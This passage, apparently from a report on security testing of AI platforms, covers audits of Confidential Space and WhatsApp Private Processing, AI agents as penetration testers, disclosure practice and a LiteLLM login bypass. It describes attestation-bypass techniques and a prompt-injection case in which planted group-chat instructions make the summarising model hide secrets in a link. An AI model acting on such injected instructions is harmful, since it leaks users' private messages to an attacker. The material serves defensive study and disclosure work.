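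In another test, the consultants copied a token out of a virtual machine and used it from their own computer to get a Google Cloud access token that was valid for about 51 minutes. They rated this finding informational. An attacker would first have to get the original token out of the machine, and anyone able to do that could probably read the container's data anyway. Still, a customer may want to know that the token works outside the machine.

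Confidential Space also has a debug version that allows remote logins. If a customer writes the Amazon access rule carelessly, the rule may let this version fetch the confidential data too, and somebody operating the machine could then steal the token. This is one of the more important warnings, but it is not among the twelve findings. Pey and colleagues put it in the threat model and in their recommendations, and say that no existing control prevents it. Google can improve its instructions, but each customer has to write the rule correctly.

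The report gives each finding a status. Google disputed two items on 14 May, and the report marks both as false positives. For one of them, Google explained that the Launcher used predictable random numbers only to spread out the timing of requests. The other twelve findings have the status "Reported". The final version, dated 14 July, contains no retest, so it is not evidence that Google fixed any of them, though Google may well have fixed some or all of them since.

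### Why a letter or certificate tells a customer less

Companies seldom give customers a report like this, partly because it could help an attacker. They tend to offer an attestation letter instead, a page in which the testing company confirms that it tested a named product on certain dates. NCC Group's *Public Report*, the web page that introduces the Confidential Space assessment, is about as short as such a letter. It names the client, the season of the test and the general method. Someone who read only that page would not learn that Intel TDX was out of scope, that the customer's access rule needed care, or that all twelve findings were still listed as open.

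A compliance certificate usually covers more ground than a penetration test, in less technical detail. An auditor may confirm that a company has a policy of yearly penetration tests and follows it. A company with such a policy is probably more careful than one without it. But a two-day test of the company's public website could satisfy the auditor, and the certificate would look the same as it would after a thorough test of the company's AI platform.

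A customer who can't get a copy of the full report can ask to read it under a confidentiality agreement. If the company refuses that too, the customer can ask for a summary of the scope, exclusions, number of person-days, image digests and retest results. The summary would fit on two pages and give little help to an attacker.

### AI agents as testers

Much of a tester's work is repetitive, and AI agents can now do a good part of it. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents test a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' system, ARTEMIS, directs a group of agents and checks their reports before submitting them. Its better configuration found nine valid flaws and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some configurations cost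 $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional.

The agents raised more false alarms than the people did. Eight of the ten people submitted only valid findings, whereas 18% of submissions from the better ARTEMIS configuration and 45% from the other were wrong. The agents also struggled with programs that need a mouse and a screen. They used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well behind the best models, so the comparison probably understates what agents can do today.

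Together the ten human testers found 49 different flaws, but no individual found more than 13, and most of the flaws were each found by only one or two testers. They had a large network to test and may have worked for as little as ten hours each, so a longer test of a smaller target should miss less. Even so, a second team would probably find flaws the first missed, and a cheap agent could serve as that second team.

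Agents still need people to help find business-logic flaws, in which a program runs as its programmers wrote it but lets a user do something the business never meant to allow. Failures of tenant separation are often flaws of this kind. According to *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), the strongest of six main agent systems, Claude Opus 4.8, found 23% of the flaws in a set built to prevent agents from relying on memorised reports. All six together, with and without access to the source code, found 63 of 132 flaws.

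The researchers then took ten of the unsolved cases, added the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and limited each attempt to an hour and $50. In one run, Sol spent the whole hour and $27.62 investigating password resets, logouts and two-factor login in a program called Grav, and never found the flaw. An hour is short compared with the 34 person-days NCC Group spent, so agents with more time might do considerably better. But a quick automated test that finds no flaws is weak evidence that a platform isolates its customers from one another.

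Agents also report flaws that aren't there, even when they supply a working demonstration. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications and demonstrated each with an attack on a local copy. Many were false alarms. Some attacks worked only because the agents' copy had different settings from the real site. In another case, an agent reported that one user could see another's data, but the business intended both to see it. An agent testing the platform in the example could make the same mistake with two employees of one customer. The company can prevent some of these mistakes by writing down before the test who may see which data, but somebody who knows the business still has to check the doubtful cases.

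Testing agents also have to deal with misleading responses from the target, since defenders sometimes plant decoys. *ATOBench* (2026) tests how agents behave when the evidence is false. Someone also has to enforce the rules of engagement. In the university experiment, one researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while a member of the IT department monitored the network. No agent left the agreed scope. A company that gives an agent a command line inside a container shared by paying customers should probably have one person watching the agent and another monitoring the network.

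## What have published tests of AI platforms found, and what did they miss?

The most informative public reports on AI platforms concern services meant to keep users' data secret even from the company running them, such as Google's Confidential Space and WhatsApp's Private Processing. The testing companies Trail of Bits and NCC Group separately examined Private Processing for Meta in the first half of 2025. Both reports came out that August, so anyone can compare what two skilled teams found in the same system.

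### How remote attestation works

Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise their messages. Phones encrypt WhatsApp messages so that Meta's servers can't read them, but the model has to read them to summarise them. Meta therefore runs the model in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. Before a phone sends any messages, it uses remote attestation to confirm that it is connected to a genuine machine running the right software. NEAR AI's customers can make the same kind of check.

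In *Security and Privacy Assessment* (2025), Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues of NCC Group explain how this works on the AMD processors that Meta uses:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the AMD chip records a measurement, which is a hash of the software loaded into the machine.
2. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys for encrypted connections. It gives a hash of the public key to the Secure Processor, a small separate computer on the same chip.
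3. The Secure Processor puts the measurement and the hash of the public key into a report. It signs the report with a key unique to that chip, for which AMD has issued a certificate.
4. The phone receives the report, AMD's certificate and the public key. It checks the signatures and confirms that the hash in the report matches the public key.
5. The phone checks that the measurement belongs to an approved image. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs a statement for each image that Meta registers, and the phone looks for the measurement in such a statement.

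If a check fails, the phone should close the connection before sending any messages. Without the key comparison in step 4, an attacker could copy a report from a genuine machine and present it with a different key.

A successful check identifies the software but does not assess its quality, so an attacker can still exploit a flaw in it, as happened at NEAR AI. Meta could also register an image containing malicious code. To deter this, Meta lets outside researchers download and inspect the images, so any malicious code is likely to be found eventually.

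To hide who is asking, the service also sends each phone's request through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes the user's IP address before passing the request to Meta. Without the address, Meta should be unable to send a particular person's messages to a machine that somebody has tampered with.

### Two reviews of one service

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes an assessment by six Trail of Bits consultants. The consultants spent two person-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure, and four on the application and the virtual machine images. They had the source code, Meta's design documents and access to machines on Meta's internal network. They read the code and also started the virtual machines under hypervisors they had modified. A hypervisor is the host program that runs virtual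 machines, and this design treats it as a possible attacker.

NCC Group sent specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI. They mostly read source code, with some testing on development systems.

| | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
| Effort | 12 person-weeks, plus 5 person-days checking repairs | 115 person-days |
| Main work | 3 to 28 February 2025 | First half of 2025, from late January |
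| Checks on repairs | April and May, with one more in August | 10 to 22 April |
| Findings | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 21: 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational |
| Repairs | 16 full, 4 partial, 8 none | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 risks accepted by Meta |

Both teams viewed the design favourably overall. Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could see users' data while the servers processed it, or that the servers kept it afterwards. But both teams also found ways a Meta insider could have broken those promises.

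Neither team examined AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware, or the services run by Fastly and Cloudflare. A less obvious gap was the inference engine, which reads every message in plain text but got less scrutiny than the systems around it. Hess and colleagues did not fully analyse the open-source software that ran the model, and Bakos Lang and colleagues excluded third-party dependencies. Meta then switched to vLLM while making repairs. Phones send the service only text, so the image-and-video flaw CVE-2026-22778 would probably have posed little danger here, but a flaw in how the engine handles text would be more serious.

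### How an insider could have passed the checks

Trail of Bits' article for a wider audience, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, explains four of the eight high-severity flaws. Any of them could have let an attacker read messages while the phone's checks still passed.

The first was in the settings. The virtual machine read details such as network addresses and port numbers from a disk that the host supplied. The measurement covers the software that the machine starts with, but it did not cover that disk. One file on the disk set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra library of code. In the attack that Hess and colleagues describe, a Meta engineer puts a malicious library on the disk and names it evil.json, so that a setup script copies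 it along with the genuine proof files. The engineer then sets LD_PRELOAD to point to it. The machine runs the engineer's code with full privileges, and its measurement doesn't change. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables and limits each value to 50 harmless characters.

The measurement also omitted the ACPI tables, which the hypervisor supplied to tell the operating system what hardware it was running on. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts, and those programs can write to memory. Hess and colleagues loaded a table for a fake device and confirmed that it had written a value of their choice to an address inside the protected machine. Meta switched to a startup program that compares the tables with a digest included in the measurement.

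The third flaw concerned security updates. AMD regularly patches the Secure Processor's firmware, so a phone should reject a chip running an old version. The phone checked the version number, but took it from the attestation report, which the firmware itself writes. An attacker who had taken over old firmware could put the newest number in the report. AMD's certificate also contains a version number, which the firmware can't alter. The phone already had the certificate, so the fix was to compare the two numbers.

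The fourth flaw allowed an attacker to reuse an old report. Reports were not tied to a particular connection, so somebody who had stolen a machine's private key once could keep presenting that key with the same report, without further access to the machine. The phone sends a random number at the start of each connection as part of TLS, the protocol that encrypts the connection. The servers now include that number in each report, and the phone rejects a report with a different one.

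Trail of Bits warns that an attacker with a stolen key could have run a fake server anywhere in the world. That seems to overstate the danger from outsiders. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that phones add another layer of encryption to their requests, which only Meta's gateway can remove, so the attacker would also need access to Meta's infrastructure, which a Meta insider may already have. The hypothetical attackers in the full Trail of Bits report are engineers who install the fake server inside Meta's network.

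Another high-severity flaw made this attack more practical. Phones accepted reports from any suitable AMD chip, even one Meta had never owned. An engineer with no access to Meta's protected machines could buy a chip, start Meta's genuine image on it and attack it at leisure. Signing keys extracted from some AMD chips were also freely available online, and AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log and considers this sufficient. The log makes misuse easier to detect, but neither team recorded the flaw as fully fixed.

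### The same flaw with different ratings

A comparison of the two lists gives seven clear matches. The teams agreed on the rating for only one of them.

| Flaw | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meta could give each phone a different encryption key and so recognise its requests | Medium | Medium |
| Phones trusted the firmware's own version number | High | Low |
| Phones accepted any suitable AMD chip | High | Low |
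| The measurement left out a settings file | High | Low |
| The length of an encrypted answer could reveal something about it | Low | Informational |
| Phones did not check which kind of image an approval was for | High | Low |
| Phones accepted approvals of any age, including for images with known flaws | Informational | Medium |

Much of the disagreement comes from the rating scales. Hess and colleagues rate the harm and list the difficulty of the attack separately, whereas Bakos Lang and colleagues combine the two in their overall rating. For instance, Bakos Lang's team agreed that the version-number flaw could have a high impact but thought it hard to exploit.

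The settings file is different because the teams disagreed about the harm it could cause. Bakos Lang and colleagues traced the same file through the same setup script and warned that somebody could change network addresses and ports without detection. They rated the impact as low and did not report the more serious risk, that the file could also make the machine run an attacker's code. A customer who counted this finding as "caught" would give NCC Group too much credit, although Meta's repair blocked both uses of the file.

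Other serious flaws appear in only one report. Bakos Lang and colleagues listed neither the ACPI attack nor another high-severity finding from Trail of Bits, that the virtual machine did not verify that its graphics processor was genuine. Without that check, a malicious device could have posed as a protected processor and copied the messages.

Among its own discoveries, NCC Group found that the phone checked Cloudflare's signed statement only if the server sent one, so a server running altered software could avoid the check by leaving the statement out. A comment in the code shows that Meta's programmers already meant to remove this exception. Hess and colleagues did not report this flaw, but they reported a related mistake in a different program, where the virtual machine noticed that a private file had failed its check but started the main service anyway.

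### Estimating what both teams missed

Biologists have a method for estimating how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and count how many of those fish have marks. If a quarter of the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish. Applied to two tests, this capture-recapture method gives

N = n1 × n2 / m

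where N is the estimated total number of flaws, n1 and n2 are the numbers that each team found, and m is the number that both found. Trail of Bits found 28 flaws and NCC Group found 21, with seven in common, so N is 28 × 21 / 7 = 84. Together the teams found 42 different flaws, which would leave another 42 that neither found.

The result depends heavily on m, and deciding what counts as a match takes judgement. The two findings about the settings file are arguably different flaws, because the teams described different attacks. Counting them separately would reduce m to six. Four other pairs are doubtful. For example, Hess and colleagues reported that the virtual machine lacked protection against Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit how processors guess ahead. Bakos Lang and colleagues reported dozens of missing kernel protections as a single finding, which didn't mention the Spectre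 settings. Counting all four pairs as matches would raise m to 11.

| Matches (m) | Estimated total (N) | Different flaws found | Estimated flaws that neither team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98 | 43 | 55 |
| 7 | 84 | 42 | 42 |
| 9 | 65 | 40 | 25 |
| 11 | 53 | 38 | 15 |

Even if seven is correct, it is so small that it could easily have been five or ten by chance. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small samples, lowers the estimate to 79, with a 95% interval from about 43 to 114.

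That interval is still valid only if the method suits the data, which is doubtful. The method treats every flaw as equally easy to find. In practice, two good teams will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which raises m and makes the estimate too low. The teams were not fully independent either, since both worked from Meta's documents and talked to its staff. Meta was already working on some of the flaws when NCC Group reported them, so its staff may have pointed both teams towards the same places.

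Differences in scope, by contrast, raise the estimate. Hess and colleagues at Trail of Bits excluded prompt injection and the filter that removes private data from the logs. Bakos Lang and colleagues examined both and reported three findings in those areas, which Trail of Bits had little chance of matching. Leaving out those three findings reduces the estimate from 84 to 72.

The teams may also have seen different versions of the code. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's servers could identify a user by issuing a faulty anonymous token and waiting for the phone to use it. Bakos Lang and colleagues wrote that the cryptography in these tokens prevents Meta from tracking users with specially made ones. Each team may have been right about the version it described, because Meta added the missing check sometime before Trail of Bits reviewed its repairs in April.

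The number of findings depends partly on how a team writes its report. Hess and colleagues have numbered findings on Meta's use of an older version of TLS, the difficulty of rebuilding its images from source, and the weak links between entries in Cloudflare's log. Bakos Lang and colleagues discuss all three in their general chapters but don't number them as findings. If they had, n2 would be 24 and m would be 10, which gives 67.

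The figure of 84 is therefore best treated as an illustration. The overlap is firmer evidence, since even on the generous count each team missed a large part of what the other found. Trail of Bits missed at least ten of NCC Group's findings, and NCC Group missed at least 17 of those from Trail of Bits, including the ACPI and graphics-processor flaws. More effort by one team would have helped somewhat, but NCC Group spent nearly twice as many days as Trail of Bits and still missed these flaws. For a system that handles private messages, a second team with different habits seems well worth the cost.

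### How many flaws get repaired

Meta fixed the serious flaws more often than the minor ones. According to Hess and colleagues, it fully fixed six of the eight high-severity flaws and partly fixed the other two, which were that any AMD chip was accepted and that the images were hard to rebuild. It fixed all four medium-severity flaws, but only one of the four low-severity flaws and five of the twelve informational ones. NCC Group recorded fixes for all three of its medium-risk findings.

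Other companies probably fix a smaller share of their flaws than Meta did. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, reports that 38% of high-risk flaws in LLM applications get fixed. Cobalt benefits if companies worry about unfinished repairs, and it may define "high-risk" differently from Trail of Bits, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But Meta had unusually strong reasons to act. It was about to launch the service, it had promised that even its own engineers couldn't read the messages, and the public would see the results.

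Some flaws in LLM applications are also hard to repair completely. Bakos Lang and colleagues wrote that untrusted text could manipulate every LLM available in the winter of 2025. They described an attack in which someone who joins a WhatsApp group late, and can't see the earlier messages, posts instructions for the model. The model then adds a link to another member's summary, with secrets from those messages hidden in the address. If that member clicks the link, the secrets go to the attacker's server. Meta stopped WhatsApp from making addresses in summaries clickable, so one click no longer sends the data, though the attacker may still be able to manipulate the model.

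Testers also meant different things when they called a flaw fixed. NCC Group found that the main service ran as root, but recorded the flaw as fixed because Meta was adding a container around the service, which NCC Group considered a suitable alternative to a restricted account. In separate advice on Meta's plans for such containers, Hess and colleagues warned that the containers would not block every route out. For the flaw that let one kind of approved machine stand in for another, NCC Group concluded that the repair effectively stopped this, whereas Trail of Bits marked the flaw as resolved but thought that some confusion between trusted machines was still possible.

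Repairs can improve between one check and the next. On 10 April, NCC Group recorded that phones would accept Cloudflare's approval of an image for 90 days. Trail of Bits, which began its check on 23 April, reported a limit of three weeks for virtual machine images. The shorter limit gives an insider much less time to bring back an old image after researchers find a flaw in it.

### Which reports become public

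Hess and colleagues state that their report became public at Meta's request. Trail of Bits delivered a full draft on 4 March, but the public version is dated 26 August, after Meta had made its repairs and written its replies. The delay was sensible because an earlier release would have helped attackers. However, a company that gets a bad report, or decides not to fix what the testers found, can keep the report private. Published reports therefore probably overstate how secure AI platforms are and how often their owners repair them.

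The published tests also cover an unusual set of products. Private Processing, Confidential Space and Google's Private AI Compute, a similar service that NCC Group has also reviewed, all require users to trust protected hardware. Their owners need outside reviewers to make their security claims believable. A company running an ordinary AI gateway has less reason to publish test results, even though it may have simpler and more dangerous flaws, such as an administrator key left at its example value.

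As with Confidential Space, the short summaries leave out a lot. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a summary page from Trail of Bits, lists all 28 findings and their severity but not which ones Meta repaired. Trail of Bits' article for a wider audience opens by saying that several vulnerabilities compromised WhatsApp's privacy model and that Meta has patched them all. It mentions the eight unrepaired findings only much later. NCC Group's web page doesn't give the number of findings.

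In the executive summary of their full report, Hess and colleagues write that Meta resolved three flaws in how it registers software and private files, but their detailed results list one of the three as unresolved. The digest for a set of private files, such as model weights and prompts, still ignored the files' names. An insider could therefore rename the files so that the machine used the wrong one, without changing the digest. Meta replied that these files can't run code and that its internal reviews make the attack less feasible.

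A company could reduce the bias by promising, before a test begins, to publish the full report by a set date whatever the testers find. It could still choose a narrow scope, but it could no longer decide whether to publish after seeing the results.

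## How does coordinated vulnerability disclosure work?

After a penetration test ends, outsiders whom nobody hired still find flaws in the same software. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) gives the vendor time to prepare a fix before anyone publishes the details.

In July 2026 CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published a guide for vendors, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). It issued the guide jointly with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Japanese, Dutch and British agencies that handle national cyber incidents. The guide is not legally binding. It cites ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on receiving vulnerability reports and publishing advisories. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the vendor's internal work between those two steps.

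### From the first message to the advisory

Suppose a researcher discovers that a company's AI gateway shows one customer another customer's usage records. The researcher first has to find the right person to tell. The agencies advise vendors to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) on their websites, along with a security.txt file, which gives contact details in a standard format that people and programs can read. They also advise keeping vulnerability reports out of the ordinary customer-support queue, where staff might overlook or accidentally reveal them. The vendor should say in the policy what a report must contain, such as a summary of the flaw or a demonstration.

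The vendor then acknowledges the report, ideally within two or three business days, and begins triage. Its staff decide whether the flaw is real, whom it could harm and how soon to fix it. They usually try to reproduce it by following the researcher's steps on a copy of the affected version. The vendor has some incentive to play a flaw down, so CISA and its partners tell vendors not to assume that customers have followed the hardening instructions. For example, a gateway's developers shouldn't dismiss a report just because their manual tells operators to put a proxy in front of the gateway, since scans keep finding servers without one.

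Triage can take up much of a small team's time. LiteLLM's *May Townhall Updates* reports that 58 security advisories were fixed and 96 closed over four weeks in spring 2026, but doesn't explain whether the 96 were mistaken reports or included the 58.

The vendor's developers write the fix. The agencies recommend that the vendor search the product for other cases of the same mistake and let the researcher check the fix before release. They also want vendors to meet the time frame in their own policy, even if that means releasing a fix outside the normal schedule.

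A CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation with permission to issue CVE numbers, decides whether the flaw gets one. Many large vendors are authorities for their own products, and GitHub issues numbers for many open-source projects. The agencies want vendors to also number the flaws their own staff find. That same month, however, Cisco began grouping related flaws under a single number and giving them the severity of the worst one, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. Customers have fewer notices to read, but the CVE count then understates the number of flaws.

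Before publication, the vendor and the finder also have to agree who else may know. Other projects may include the vulnerable code and need time to prepare releases, but every extra person who knows could leak the flaw, even by accident. LiteLLM accepted this risk in November 2026 when it opened a private registry, which receives fixes for its most severe flaws first so that some organisations can update before attackers can study the public patch. Everyone else runs the vulnerable version in the meantime, and anyone with access to the private fix can work out what it repairs.

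The vendor and the researcher usually agree on the publication date. The advisory should give the affected versions, the cause, the severity, the CVE number, the fix, any temporary protection and whether attackers are already using the flaw. The agencies want the advisory to be free to read without a login and to credit the researcher if the researcher agrees. They oppose silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs a flaw without mentioning it in the release notes. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) objects that far fewer users install a fix when nobody has told them what it is for.

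### When the vendor doesn't answer

A researcher who gets no reply can turn to a coordinator, an organisation that passes reports between finders and vendors. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, is among the oldest. The US agency CISA also coordinates disclosures, as do national incident-response teams in many other countries. A coordinator can look for a better contact, and a vendor that ignored an unknown researcher may well answer a government agency. Coordinators can also assess the flaw and get it a CVE number. They are most useful when one flaw affects many products, because someone has to get all the vendors to agree on a publication date.

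A coordinator can't make a vendor write a fix, but it can publish the vulnerability. CERT/CC's long-standing default is to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. CISA reserves the right to do the same when a vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule. An advisory without a fix still lets operators protect themselves, for instance by blocking a port or switching off a feature.

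### The argument over deadlines

Many researchers set a deadline even when the vendor answers. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, sets one from the start. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30873* (2026) lists another LiteLLM flaw, which was reported to the vendor on 8 May 2026 with a deadline of 5 September, 120 days later.

Disclosure deadlines exist mainly because the vendor decides how long to take over a fix, while its users carry most of the risk. Without a deadline, a vendor can keep postponing the fix for more urgent work. Keeping the flaw secret also protects users less than it seems to, because someone else may find it and not report it.

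Some fixes are hard to finish by a rigid deadline. Fixing a flaw in a shared library may require changes in dozens of products, and a volunteer who maintains the library at weekends can't hire more staff. If the researcher publishes on day 90 and the fix arrives on day 100, attackers have ten days to use the published details before a patch is available. A rushed fix can also be incomplete.

CISA and its partners tell vendors to set a time frame in their disclosure policy and adjust it together with the researcher, but they don't specify how long it should be. It can be a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation. This seems right to me, but it leaves open what happens when the vendor and researcher disagree.

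A researcher could set a default date for publishing the vulnerability, extend it only if the vendor makes visible progress, and bring it forward if attacks begin. This would keep pressure on the vendor without punishing it for a difficult fix.

### Policies and bounties

A vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) tells outsiders how to report flaws and what testing the vendor allows. It doesn't have to offer money. A bug bounty needs a VDP plus a list of what the vendor pays for reported flaws. The agencies treat the policy as the first step and a bounty as something to consider later.

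Bounties attract skilled researchers, but they also attract people who send in weak reports, so many vendors pay only for the worst flaws. LiteLLM, for example, pays only for reports of supply-chain compromise and of access to the gateway without a login. Researchers can still report less serious flaws, but they aren't paid for them.

Some bounty programmes require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. A vendor can then pay for a report, leave the flaw unfixed and forbid the finder from disclosing it. The agencies advise against blanket non-disclosure terms, and tell vendors who hire an outside bounty company to check whether its contract includes such terms.

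### What safe harbour can promise

Under computer-crime laws, whether access is illegal often depends on whether the system's owner authorised it. In a safe-harbour clause, the vendor authorises access in advance for anyone who makes a good-faith effort to follow its disclosure policy. Under the sample clause in CISA's guide, the vendor "will not recommend or pursue legal action related to your research". The vendor also promises to make the authorisation known if a third party sues the researcher.

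Under that last promise, the vendor will only confirm that it gave permission. It doesn't agree to pay for a lawyer, and it can't stop the lawsuit. As with a penetration test, it also can't authorise access to systems that belong to somebody else.

A vendor can't grant immunity from prosecution either. Its permission is useful evidence for the defence, but a prosecutor may decide that the researcher went beyond it, and a researcher in another country may face a different law. *Policy Pulse* points out that the July guidance did not change the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the British Computer Misuse Act. The day before the agencies published the guidance, members of the House of Lords pressed the British government for a legal defence for researchers. The government replied that this belonged in a different bill, which it had not yet published.

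The agencies ask vendors to make the scope as wide as possible because real attackers ignore such limits. But they also suggest prohibiting researchers from copying or changing data, guessing passwords by brute force or overloading the service, and they want researchers to stop once they have confirmed a flaw. In the usage-records example, the researcher could open two accounts and use one to read the other's records, without touching a real customer's. With open-source software such as vLLM, researchers can often avoid putting customers' data or the service at risk by testing a copy on their own machine. Safe harbour matters more for hosted services, which outsiders can test only on the vendor's computers.

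### Reporting under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For severe security incidents affecting a product, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

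These reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting deadline doesn't start when a researcher reports a flaw that nobody has exploited. When reporting is required, it is in tension with the advice to keep embargoes small, because officials may learn of a flaw well before anybody has a fix.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to manufacturers, meaning companies that place software or connected devices on the EU market under their own name. Volunteers who contribute to an open-source project are not manufacturers, and the Act does not cover projects that nobody supplies commercially. A company that makes money from its open-source program usually counts as a manufacturer. LiteLLM's developers sell an enterprise edition, so they probably have to report exploited flaws in it if they sell it in the EU.

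The Act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that give lasting support to projects meant for commercial use. Stewards must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, but they don't face fines.

### The Host-header bypass in LiteLLM

In 2026, a flaw in Starlette let strangers bypass LiteLLM's login. Starlette is an open-source framework that handles web requests for many Python programs, including LiteLLM and vLLM. The case shows how the disclosure steps can go when the flaw is in code that another project maintains.

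A web request contains a path, such as /admin, and a separate Host header with the website's name. Starlette rebuilt the full address from the two without checking the Host header for invalid characters, so an attacker could make the path in the rebuilt address differ from the real one. LiteLLM's login check used the rebuilt path, while the server acted on the real path. Someone without a login could therefore reach a protected management function with a request that the login check treated as public.

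The flaw has two CVE numbers, which caused some confusion. CVE-2026-48710 is the mistake in Starlette, and CVE-2026-49468 is the resulting hole in LiteLLM.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January | The security company X41 D-Sec finds the Starlette flaw while auditing vLLM |
| 4 February | X41 D-Sec reports it, and Starlette's maintainer replies the next day |
| 1 March | The maintainer proposes a patch |
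| 21 May | The maintainer releases the patch in Starlette 1.0.1; X41 D-Sec publishes its advisory the next day |
| 28 May | LiteLLM's advisory appears in GitHub's database |
| 1 June | LiteLLM publishes a notice for users |
| 22 June | LiteLLM's own CVE record becomes public |
| 26 August | Microsoft describes a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway |
| 2 September | CISA lists the Starlette flaw as exploited |

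The early dates come from X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026). The patch was released 106 days after the report. A 45-day deadline would have expired on 21 March and a 90-day deadline on 5 May, both after the patch was written but before it was released. SecWest's *BadHost* criticises the wait of nearly three months after the patch was ready for review, and the lack of a broad warning at release.

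OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) is kinder to the maintainer, pointing out that he or she was dealing with many other reports and owed users nothing. OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges security audits of open-source software, managed the vLLM audit. Without a fix in Starlette, thousands of projects would have had to protect themselves one by one. Both assessments seem fair. Still, the secret was less safe than it looked, because another researcher had found the same flaw. In *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, nic-lovin describes reporting it in February.

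Severity was another source of disagreement. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, gives the Starlette flaw a score of 6.5 (medium). MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the record for LiteLLM's own flaw, lists a score of 9.5 (critical) on a newer version of the scale. The lower score is defensible for a library that only reports the wrong path, since the harm depends on what other programs do with that path. But an operator who saw only the 6.5 could easily have postponed the update. OSTIF published fuller details on 26 May because people were updating too slowly.

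Two outside researchers, Le The Thang and Kim Ngoc Chung, reported the bypass to LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Fixed in 1.84.0+* doesn't give the date of their report, so readers can't tell how quickly the developers acted. LiteLLM updated its own hosted service before publishing the advisory. Everyone else got the fix in version 1.84.0, which was out by 26 May. The developers then looked for other places where the gateway relied on the rebuilt path and corrected those in later versions.

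They also backported the work, adding it to older versions they still supported. This was valuable because 1.84.0 changed a great deal besides security. LiteLLM's release notes, *v1.84.0*, tell operators to read a long list of changed behaviour before upgrading a working system. An operator who could stay on the 1.83 line and install 1.83.10-stable.patch.3 avoided most of the risk from those changes.

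LiteLLM's notice includes much of what the five agencies ask for: the cause, the affected versions, temporary protections and credit to the finders. But it has no severity score, doesn't state whether anyone had exploited the flaw, and links to Starlette's CVE number instead of LiteLLM's. The correct number became public only on 22 June, 25 days after the date that Wiz's *CVE-2026-49468* gives for the advisory. Red Hat, which ships LiteLLM in some of its products, logged the flaw 24 minutes after the CVE record appeared. Large downstream users evidently watch those records closely, so publishing one late can delay their response.

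Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at an exposed LiteLLM gateway. The attacker took the keys for model providers, copied database records containing customers' virtual keys, installed a cryptocurrency miner and left a way to get back in. Microsoft has high confidence that the attacker probably entered through the gateway. It considers the evidence consistent with an attack that combined the Starlette flaw with CVE-2026-42271, a LiteLLM flaw that let a logged-in user run commands, but this isn't proven. Microsoft doesn't say when the break-in happened.

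Exploiting the second flaw required a login, so on its own it seems to fall outside the two classes of vulnerability that LiteLLM's bounty pays for. Combined with a way to bypass the login, it could give an attacker without an account control of the gateway.

CISA gave US federal civilian agencies until 16 September to deal with the Starlette flaw. CISA's listing may not be independent confirmation of the attack, because the references CISA added to the CVE record include Microsoft's article. The listing is also under Starlette's CVE number. An operator who followed only MITRE's record for LiteLLM's CVE number would have missed the warning, because that record, last updated in July, gives exploitation as "none".

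An attacker can still use stolen keys after the operator installs the update. LiteLLM advised operators of exposed gateways to replace any API keys created while the gateway was vulnerable, and to check their logs for unexpected changes. That isn't enough for the break-in Microsoft describes, because the attacker could read keys that had existed for months. Microsoft recommends replacing all credentials associated with an exposed gateway, including the operator's keys for its model providers.

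## Which flaws will AI vendors accept reports about?

Everyone agreed that the LiteLLM login bypass was a vulnerability, and argued only about its severity and timing. With AI products, the finder and the vendor often disagree about whether there is a vulnerability. The answer affects whether the finder gets paid, which department reads the report and whether the public hears about the flaw.

### The policies of 264 vendors

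In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a USENIX Security paper, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products rely heavily on AI. They took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market-research firm. The sample includes model providers, AI application makers and sellers of machine-learning tools, but not firms that only put a chatbot on their website.

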